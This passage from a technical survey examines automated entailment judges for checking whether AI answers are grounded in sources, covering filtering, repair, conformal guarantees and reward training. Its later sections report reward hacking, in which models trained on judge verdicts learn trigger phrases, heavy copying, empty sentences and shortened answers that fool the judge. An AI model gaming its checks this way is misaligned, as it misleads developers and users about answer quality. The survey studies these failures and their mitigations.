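The new judges are clearly better than the old ones, whose average J was 0.13. With a J that low, a true difference of 8 points between two systems would have appeared as about 1 point. But the new judges are still much weaker than pplx and gpt-6-sol were on RAGTruth, perhaps because the documents are longer. Some of the human ratings may also be wrong, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

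The leaderboard doesn't correct for these errors. People found 21% of the 320 rated responses ungrounded, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 23% and GPT-5 flagged 36%. The average of the two models' rates is 30%.

The current judges have an average false rejection rate of 22% and an average J of 0.36. At these rates, a system that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. The best published grounding score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its responses may be grounded much more often than 74.2% of the time. If the error rates in the human comparison apply to its responses, about 10% or fewer are ungrounded. That estimate could easily be off by 10 points, because the error rates were measured on only 320 responses.

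Most scores on the board have a margin of about 2 points. Even if the judges' error rates were known exactly and were the same for every system, a 2-point margin in the judged rate would mean one of nearly 6 points in the true rate.

Better statistical methods can't help much when judges are this weak. Suppose 20% of a system's responses are ungrounded and people label a random sample of all its responses. Using PPI++ to combine those labels with an unlimited number of GPT-5's verdicts would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 11%, roughly as much as labelling 13% more responses by hand.

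## Filtering, repairing and certifying single answers

Errors that cancel out in an average still affect individual answers. In the earlier example, pplx's judged rate was almost exactly right, but a system that withheld every response pplx flagged would lose 29 supported responses in every 1,000 and still show readers 32 unsupported ones.

### How many flags are right

With a base rate π, a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate r, a judge correctly flags a share π(1 − a) of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)r. The precision of its flags is the share that are correct:

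precision = π(1 − a) / [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)r]

These are the results for the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth:

| True unsupported rate | pplx: precision of flags | gpt-6-sol: precision of flags | pplx: accepted responses that are unsupported | gpt-6-sol: accepted responses that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 70% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
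| 35% | 92% | 64% | 15% | 4% |

A judge's precision falls as the system it judges improves, because more of the system's responses are sound and could be falsely rejected. The statistical corrections used to estimate overall rates don't help, because they adjust the total without identifying which flags are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let A be the cost of keeping an unsupported claim and R the cost of removing a supported one. If the judge gives a well-calibrated probability p that the source supports a claim, keeping the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and removing it has an expected cost of pR. Keeping it is cheaper when

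p > A / (A + R)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping an unsupported claim is nine times as bad, it is 0.9.

Many judges are poorly calibrated, so it is safer to count both kinds of error at several thresholds, using labelled claims. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for a prompted model, Qwen-2.5-32B. They compared its scores with human annotations for 6,921 claims from RAGTruth answers, of which 1,206 were unsupported. The last three columns below give the total cost when keeping an unsupported claim is 1, 9 or 20 times as costly as removing a supported one:

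| Threshold | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims kept | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 9:1 | Cost at 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 1,206 | 1,206 | 10,854 | 24,120 |
| 0.10 | 1,098 | 254 | 1,352 | 3,384 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 1,549 | 171 | 1,720 | 3,088 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 2,217 | 108 | 2,325 | 3,189 | 4,377 |

When a miss is as bad as a false flag, flagging nothing is better than using the judge at any of these thresholds. A threshold of 0.50 is best when a miss is 9 times as bad as a false flag, and 0.90 is best when it is 20 times as bad. The F1 score was highest at 0.10, but that threshold is the best of those tested only when a miss is between about 1.2 and 4.7 times as bad as a false flag.

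### Repairing flagged claims

At the threshold of 0.50, the judge flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 were unsupported, giving a precision of 0.40. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, and its balanced accuracy of 79% is ordinary. Precision is low because only 17% of the claims were unsupported and the judge wrongly rejected 27% of the supported ones. The true precision may be somewhat higher, since RAGTruth's annotators missed some errors and Mulakkayala and colleagues could only approximately match claims to the marked passages.

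They then tested three ways of repairing flagged claims in 916 answers that a separate detector had marked as faulty. The simplest deleted each flagged claim. The second replaced it with the most similar source passage. In the third, a smaller model rewrote the claim, and the system tried a source passage if the rewrite failed. A check rejected new text if it contained numbers, dates or names that were not in the source, or if the judge still labelled it unsupported. If nothing passed, the system deleted the claim.

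In one example, the source says that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, and the claim adds that she was arrested on March 26. Deletion removed the whole claim. The other two methods dropped the arrest date and kept the possible sentence.

Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported:

| Repair | Claims kept | Still unsupported: Qwen | Still unsupported: Llama | Still unsupported: Gemma |
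|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Deletion | 62% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Source passage | 72% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewriting | 79% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

Deletion has the best scores, but this measure rewards any method that removes more text, and an empty answer would score perfectly. The percentages are also unreliable. People had marked no errors in 176 of the original answers, yet the three judges found something unsupported in 74%, 78% and 98% of them.

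The repairs also changed 83.5% of these 176 answers. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it changed, and rewriting removed 1.3. Some of the edits may have corrected errors that the annotators missed, but at a precision of 0.40, deletion removes about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones. Replacement can also do damage that the figures don't capture. In one restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence criticizing the menu, which the study counted as kept content. Nobody rated how useful the repaired answers were, so the study can't show whether any of the repairs helped readers.

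### When a correction creates an error

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) traced how rewriting affected individual claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claim that seemed to contradict them, for up to three rounds. Four retrieval set-ups with three runs each produced 1,920 final answers.

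The judge flagged 606 claims in the first round. A manual audit found that 284 of them (47%) contradicted the guidelines and 235 agreed with them. Another 50 were correct according to other sources but absent from the guidelines, and 37 followed a different edition. Masimov and colleagues count only the 284 as correct flags. If a flag is correct whenever the guidelines don't support the claim, the last two groups also count as correct, and precision rises to 61%.

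Many of the flags concerned the same claim, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to the genuine errors and to the claims that the judge had misread:

| Outcome | Genuine errors (59) | Wrongly flagged claims (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
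| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting corrected 64% of the genuine errors but turned a fifth of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. When the judge rejects a correct claim, the rewriter has to change something that was already right. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors the study counted in final answers.

The study reports that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors in claims that the judge still rejected. A physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers, so the true share of flawed answers is probably well above 1.7%.

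Verdicts were right more often when checks agreed. Of the claims flagged under all four retrieval set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. The physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims. Of the 11 that a second judge disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. A developer could use such disagreements to decide which claims a person should check.

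### Choosing the best of many answers

Instead of repairing an answer, a system can write several and return one that the judge accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often this succeeds. Suppose each answer to a question has the same chance π of being unsupported, and the judge's errors on different answers are independent. The judge then accepts a share

s = (1 − π)(1 − r) + πa

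of the answers. If the system writes N answers and picks one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it returns a supported answer is

[(1 − π)(1 − r) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are supported, and it sets a ceiling that more samples can't raise. If half of the answers are unsupported, the two judges from RAGTruth would give these success rates:

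| Answers written | pplx | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 74% | 79% |
| 8 | 75% | 90% |
| No limit | 75% | 92% |

The lenient judge, pplx, does better when the system writes only a few answers, but the strict judge does better when there are many. With many answers, a wrong rejection only means that the system has to try again.

The ceiling is lower for hard questions. If 90% of the answers are unsupported, it falls to 25% for pplx and 57% for gpt-6-sol. An answer that passes only after many failed attempts therefore deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed.

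Asking more judges may not improve results, because judges can make the same mistakes. In a set of maths problems that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

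Returning the highest-scoring answer can make the problem worse, because it favors the answers the judge overrates most. Suppose 2% of answers contain a kind of unsupported claim that always gets the top score. A system that writes one answer returns such a claim 2% of the time, but a system that writes 50 and returns the highest-scoring one does so about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Whether this happens depends on how accurate the judge is at the very top of its scale. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score solved 86% to 93% of the maths problems, while relying on judges' verdicts solved about 81%. On the science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, worse than a single judge call. These tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them, so the figures may not carry over to entailment judges.

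### Conformal factuality

A developer may want a guarantee, such as that at most 10% of answers contain an unsupported claim after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to provide one even if the judge is inaccurate. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration answers like those the system will produce, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
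2. Have the judge score every claim.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or zero if it has none.
4. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest. For an error target α, the cutoff is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th lowest recorded score. Suppose that score is 0.83 and the judge gives the four claims in the airline summary scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.88. The filter deletes the third claim, that experts disagree with the airlines about weather, which is the one the transcript doesn't support.

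If a new answer is of the same kind as the calibration answers, the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 recorded scores. In the lowest 90 places, the score is at or below the cutoff, so the filter deletes that claim and every other unsupported one. At least one unsupported claim survives when the score is in the top ten places, so the error rate is 10%, ignoring ties.

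Step 3 can summarize an answer with one number because the filtered outputs are nested. Raising the cutoff can remove claims but never adds or changes them. If a cutoff removes every unsupported claim, so does every higher cutoff. The filter ensures this, so the scores don't need isotonic projection.

A system that rewrites claims can lose this property, because a stricter setting might introduce a new error. Mohri and Hashimoto allow for this by recording the setting above which every output is free of errors. The error rate still can't exceed 10%, but only nesting guarantees that the filter isn't much stricter than necessary, which in this example means an error rate of at least 9%.

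### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones, but poor scores make the filter delete more. Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, tested this on 125 biographies. They scored each claim by how strongly three models' answers supported it, and labeled the claims using Wikipedia. With a 10% target, 90.6% of the filtered biographies contained no unsupported claim. But the filter left 60% of the biographies empty, which counts as a success, and kept only 3.1% of the supported claims. Random scores also met the target, keeping 0.6% of the supported claims.

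The biographies had about 41 claims each, of which about 24 were unsupported. In nine out of ten answers, the cutoff has to be higher than the score of every unsupported claim, so it depends on the scorer's worst mistakes. The losses were much smaller on a set of medical answers in which 89% of claims were supported. There the filter kept 37% of the supported claims and left 16% of the answers empty, although the average error rate, 10.2%, was slightly above the target.

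Raters noticed the missing content when Rahali and colleagues asked them to compare filtered and unfiltered answers. Excluding ties, the filtered version won only 18% of the votes on usefulness. Mohri and Hashimoto got a better result with a looser error target of 20%, keeping about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies while raising the share of biographies without errors from about a quarter to 80%.

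The guarantee is also an average over all answers. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, studied a related method that returns a set of answers meant to include at least one that is correct. A single cutoff failed too often on hard questions and returned more answers than necessary on easy ones, so they let the cutoff vary with features of the question.

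The calibration answers must also resemble the new ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on claims by a small Qwen model. The share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, so developers should recalibrate when they change the model that writes the answers.

### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time can leave an argument missing a step. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a solution that computes two slopes and then sets them equal. The original filter deleted the step that computed the second slope but kept the step that used it.

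They call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background facts and the claims before it. To enforce this, they have GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. At each cutoff, the filter keeps a claim only if the claim and everything it depends on pass. A stricter cutoff can only remove more claims, so the outputs remain nested. They then calibrate on whole filtered answers, counting an answer as an error if any remaining claim is false or is missing a claim it depends on.

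On competition maths problems, this method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the filtered answers were coherently factual. Applying the original filter and then removing the claims left without a basis also produced coherent answers, but deleted more claims than necessary for a given target. The graphs are better suited to reasoning than to lists of facts. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw them for biographies, the results made no sense and some contained loops.

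### When a judge supplies the labels

Conformal factuality controls errors as the calibration labels define them. Mohri and Hashimoto state that the labels may come from experts, crowd workers or an automated checker, and that the guarantee holds for whichever definition of entailment the labeler uses. If an entailment judge supplies the labels, the guarantee is that the judge would rarely find an unsupported claim in a filtered answer, though a careful reader might find one much more often.

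If the labelling judge falsely accepts the highest-scoring unsupported claim in an answer, step 3 records a lower score, which can make the cutoff too low. Suppose every answer has one unsupported claim, with a score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With correct labels, many calibration answers and a 10% target, the cutoff is about 0.90. Now suppose that the labelling judge misses 30% of these claims:

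| Which unsupported claims the labelling judge misses | Cutoff | Answers with an unsupported claim after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 10% |
| A random 30% | 0.86 | 14% |
| The 30% with the highest scores | 0.60 | 40% |

The last row describes the main danger when the labels and the scores come from similar judges, because similar judges tend to wrongly accept the same claims. If one judge supplies both and labels a claim as supported whenever its score is above 0.5, no recorded score can exceed 0.5. The filter then keeps every claim the judge would have accepted anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing.

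False rejections have the opposite effect. If the labelling judge rejects a supported claim that has a high score, step 3 may record that score, which raises the cutoff and causes the filter to delete many supported claims. With a false rejection rate of 10% and independent errors, the judge has a 65% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one claim in an answer with ten supported claims.

GPT-4o produced the labels for the 125 biographies. Rahali and colleagues compared a second judge, GPT-5.1, with human labels and found that it missed 9 of 28 unsupported claims. They didn't measure GPT-4o's miss rate in this way, but if it is similar, the true error rate could be well above the target. But people also checked 198 claims that the filter had kept and found 83% supported, about the same share as the automatic labels gave.

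*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) tested the effect of wrong labels, using image descriptions. Its method limits the average share of kept claims that are unsupported, rather than the share of answers with any error. Removing a supported claim can raise the share of unsupported claims, so the guarantee cannot rely on nesting. It uses a looser statistical bound, which guarantees an average of at most 17% when the nominal target is 10%.

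They calibrated on 400 descriptions after flipping some of the claim labels at random, then measured the results on 100 others with the original labels:

| Labels flipped | Cutoff | Kept claims that were unsupported | Descriptions left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1% | 77% |

The noise made the filter stricter but did not break the guarantee. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same with judges that choose the better of two answers. When the researchers flipped 20% of the calibration labels, many of their systems gave almost no verdicts.

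Random flips are less harmful than false acceptances alone because most high-scoring claims are supported. Suppose 5% of the claims above a cutoff are unsupported. Flipping 15% of the labels at random relabels about 14% of these claims from supported to unsupported, and less than 1% the other way. The unsupported share then appears to be 18.5%, so the method raises the cutoff. A judge that makes only false acceptances has the opposite effect, because every wrong label makes the filter look safer than it is. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that such a systematic bias could make the cutoff too low.

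Studies of conformal prediction, the general method behind conformal factuality, support this distinction. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that noisy labels usually make the results more cautious, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can also make them less cautious, depending on how it corrupts the labels. Most of the judges discussed earlier accept unsupported claims more often than they reject supported ones, so it isn't safe to assume that their labels would make the results more cautious.

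A human annotator may not have to label every claim for calibration. Step 3 needs only the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each answer, so the annotator can check claims from the highest score down and stop at the first one that the source doesn't support.

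## Training a model on an entailment judge's verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes it write more of whatever the judge accepts, whereas filtering removes bad answers without changing the model. Returning the highest-scoring of many answers already favours those the judge overrates, and training can teach the model to write such answers routinely.

### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) trained a summarizer of BBC articles this way. The reward was the log-probability that the 11-billion-parameter NLI classifier from *TRUE* assigned to "entailed". A KL penalty lowered the reward as the model's word choices moved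 away from those of the original summarizer.

The share of summaries the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. People rated 100 summaries from each version of the model and judged 27% supported before training and 57% after. They also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering the main points.

But after training, the judge missed most of the remaining errors. Before training, people found 73% of summaries unsupported and the judge rejected 36%, so it accepted at least half of the unsupported ones. After training, people found 43% unsupported and the judge rejected only 5%, so it accepted at least 88% of the unsupported ones. Training seems to have removed mainly the errors that the judge could detect. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that was not in the article.

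Most recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and measured the share of each answer's claims that web pages supported. They chose the pair with the largest gap in that share, provided that the lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without that condition, the higher-scoring answer tends to be shorter, and the model learns to write less.

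Seo and colleagues consider large judges impractical for training because it requires so many verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed up to five seconds per answer, even when they ran the checks in parallel on 32 processors.

### Random errors slow learning

Let y be 1 if the source supports a response and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward R be 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. An unsupported response earns an average reward of a, the false acceptance rate. A supported one earns 1 − r, where r is the false rejection rate. Both cases fit one formula:

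E[R | y] = a + (1 − a − r)y = a + Jy

A model whose responses are supported a fraction s of the time therefore receives an average reward of a + Js, and two models' average rewards differ by J(s₁ − s₂). If J is positive and the error rates are the same for both models, the model with the higher s has the higher average reward. For the invented judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, J is 0.6, so raising s from 80% to 90% raises the average reward from 0.78 to 0.84.

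Subtracting the group average removes a. Dividing by the standard deviation σ then makes the average advantage of a supported response J/σ higher than that of an unsupported one. If half of the responses are supported, this gap is 2 for a perfect judge and about 1.2 for the invented judge, so the model learns about 60% as fast with the invented judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run in an idealized model of GRPO. If u is the share of bad responses and η the learning rate, then

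du/dt = −η(J/σ)u²(1 − u)²

A positive J drives u towards 0, a negative J drives it towards 1, and a J of zero pushes it neither way. As long as J is positive, noise in the judge's verdicts slows training without changing where u ends up. The slowdown is greatest late in training, when u falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect judge but only 1/t with one that sometimes rejects good responses. At that stage, training ten times as long cuts the remaining errors by a factor of 100 with the perfect judge and 10 with the imperfect one.

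Tests with artificial noise, mostly on programming and mathematics, broadly agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a programming model's peak score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. J is zero when both rates are 50%, so 0.781 is roughly what the model could reach without useful feedback.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes limits to the theory. With a KL penalty or a fixed training budget, slower learning can produce a worse final model. False acceptances also do more damage than false rejections at the same J. In one programming test, accuracy was 20.8% without noise. At a J of 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

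A developer who knows the error rates could use (R − a)/J as the reward, since its expected value is y. This has no effect in standard GRPO, because group normalization cancels the correction. Corrections applied after normalization have helped with random errors, but one failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

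The argument above assumes fixed error rates, but a judge's error rates depend on how responses are written, which training changes. Suppose a judge accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of unsupported responses contain it at first. This adds only about one percentage point to the false acceptance rate, so J can still be high. But every response with the phrase gets full reward, so the model can learn to include it in nearly every response, and the judge then accepts nearly all of them.

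*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect a model trained on its verdicts, using arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model ended with 0.6% accuracy when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it brought.

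Support judges also have triggers, phrases that raise a summary's score without making it better supported. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". Adding such a phrase to a summary raised scores from SummaC, MiniCheck and two other trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. On their own, the phrases scored over 0.2 higher than the summaries. In one hand-picked example, adding "The document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49.

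Harmless edits could also lower a score. MiniCheck often gave a lower score to a sentence reworded with a negation, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed". GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompted judge, was much less sensitive to all these edits. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't train a model on the scores, but reinforcement learning would search for phrases that affect the scores far more thoroughly than they did.

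### Copying, vagueness and short answers

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that MiniCheck 7B accepted. Let ρ be the share of sentences copied from the passages, c the judge's acceptance rate for copied sentences and w its acceptance rate for sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then

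R = w + ρ(c − w)

Copied sentences nearly always pass, so c is larger than w, and the model can raise its reward by copying more without writing any more reliably. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on the ASQA question set. A sentence counts as empty if the judge accepts it given only the question, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected short answers appear.

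| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39% | 74 | 22% | 6% | 46% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 73% | 14 | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39% | 60 | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 12% | 37 | 67% | 65% | 20% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53% | 56 | 17% | 2% | 42% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 45% | 60 | 22% | 6% | 44% |

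Every method raised the reward and made the answers less useful. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. The copying penalty led to even more refusals and empty sentences.

A better judge wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to copy from the source. In RAGTruth, people marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others, so copying would raise a model's reward even if the judge always agreed with people. The judges' leniency towards copied text adds to this incentive.

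Short answers have a similar advantage, because an answer with one safe claim gets as high a support score as an answer with fifty correct ones. The advantage grows when every claim must pass, because each extra claim is another chance for the judge to reject a correct answer. Even if the judge's errors on single claims are random, they then create a systematic bias against long answers.

Roit and colleagues found that their main summarizer's output shrank from 21.7 words to 17.7 during training, and their smallest summarizer's output shrank to about half the length of the reference summaries. They also examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27 the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". Some of these changes are sensible corrections, but the model gets the same reward for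 dropping a correct detail.

### Adding other goals to the reward

One remedy is to reward detail and relevance as well as support. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights λ and μ, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's:

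| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

When the reward counted detail but not relevance, the model padded its answers with true but loosely related facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said he was an immigration attorney and then wrote at length about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this and lowered support by less than two points.

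*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. It fell to 51.7% with a reward based on the share of supported claims, and to 66.9% with DPO. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4% with the simpler reward and by 22.8% with the one based on supported claims.

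The simple reward gives no partial credit for a change of style, and the number of correct claims stayed almost the same. But an invented detail passes if the pages never mention it, so the reward is less suitable for a model that must stick to a given source.

A contradiction penalty can also fail because of how a formula combines scores. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which uses NLI scores to guide a search for answers rather than to train a model, penalizes contradictions severely. But it keeps only each sentence's best score across several pieces of evidence, so a single neutral piece can hide a contradiction in another.

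Pham and colleagues' method, authored-sentence credit, gives a sentence credit only if it is mostly not copied, the judge doesn't accept it from the question alone, and the judge accepts it from the passages. The method also gives each sentence its own advantage. Standard GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer, which in their samples reinforced 59% of the empty sentences whose probability it changed.

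The experiments covered four models and five datasets. In the median case, the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell. But the models also answered more questions that the passages couldn't answer, so fewer refusals are not always an improvement. The method can't stop the models from using phrases that fool the judge, because two of its three tests rely on that same judge.

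### Checking with other judges and people

If the judge that supplied the rewards also measures the result, responses that exploit its errors will count as improvements. Pham and colleagues therefore used a judge from another model family to measure the share of unsupported sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B on the ELI5 dataset, that judge's verdicts put the share among the model's own sentences at 27.9% before training and 17.4% after. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, reported a fall from 33.2% to 24.8%. The improvement was real but apparently smaller than the judge's verdicts indicated, though the two checks may not have covered the same sentences. The 46% rise in supported sentences was measured with a smaller MiniCheck model, which may make some of the same errors as the one used in training.

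Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used different judges for training and evaluation, but had no human checks. Evaluating with a separate judge helps less than it seems to, because different judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges wrote answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them.

Developers can also retrain the judge on model outputs that have fooled it. In one set of tests on mathematics, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Retraining the judge on known triggers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other triggers that made the retrained judge accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

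Trusted labels during training work better, but the model may need a lot of them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, models that had stopped improving recovered when a correct checker was used at every tenth training step. Preventing a collapse took a correct checker at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger. When the task is to check whether a source supports a response, the trusted checker would usually be a person, so labelling half of the steps would be very expensive. None of the studies above that trained models for support tried this.

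A cheaper use of human labels is to measure the judge's two error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. A rise in the false acceptance rate would show that the model is learning to exploit the judge, even while the reward keeps improving.
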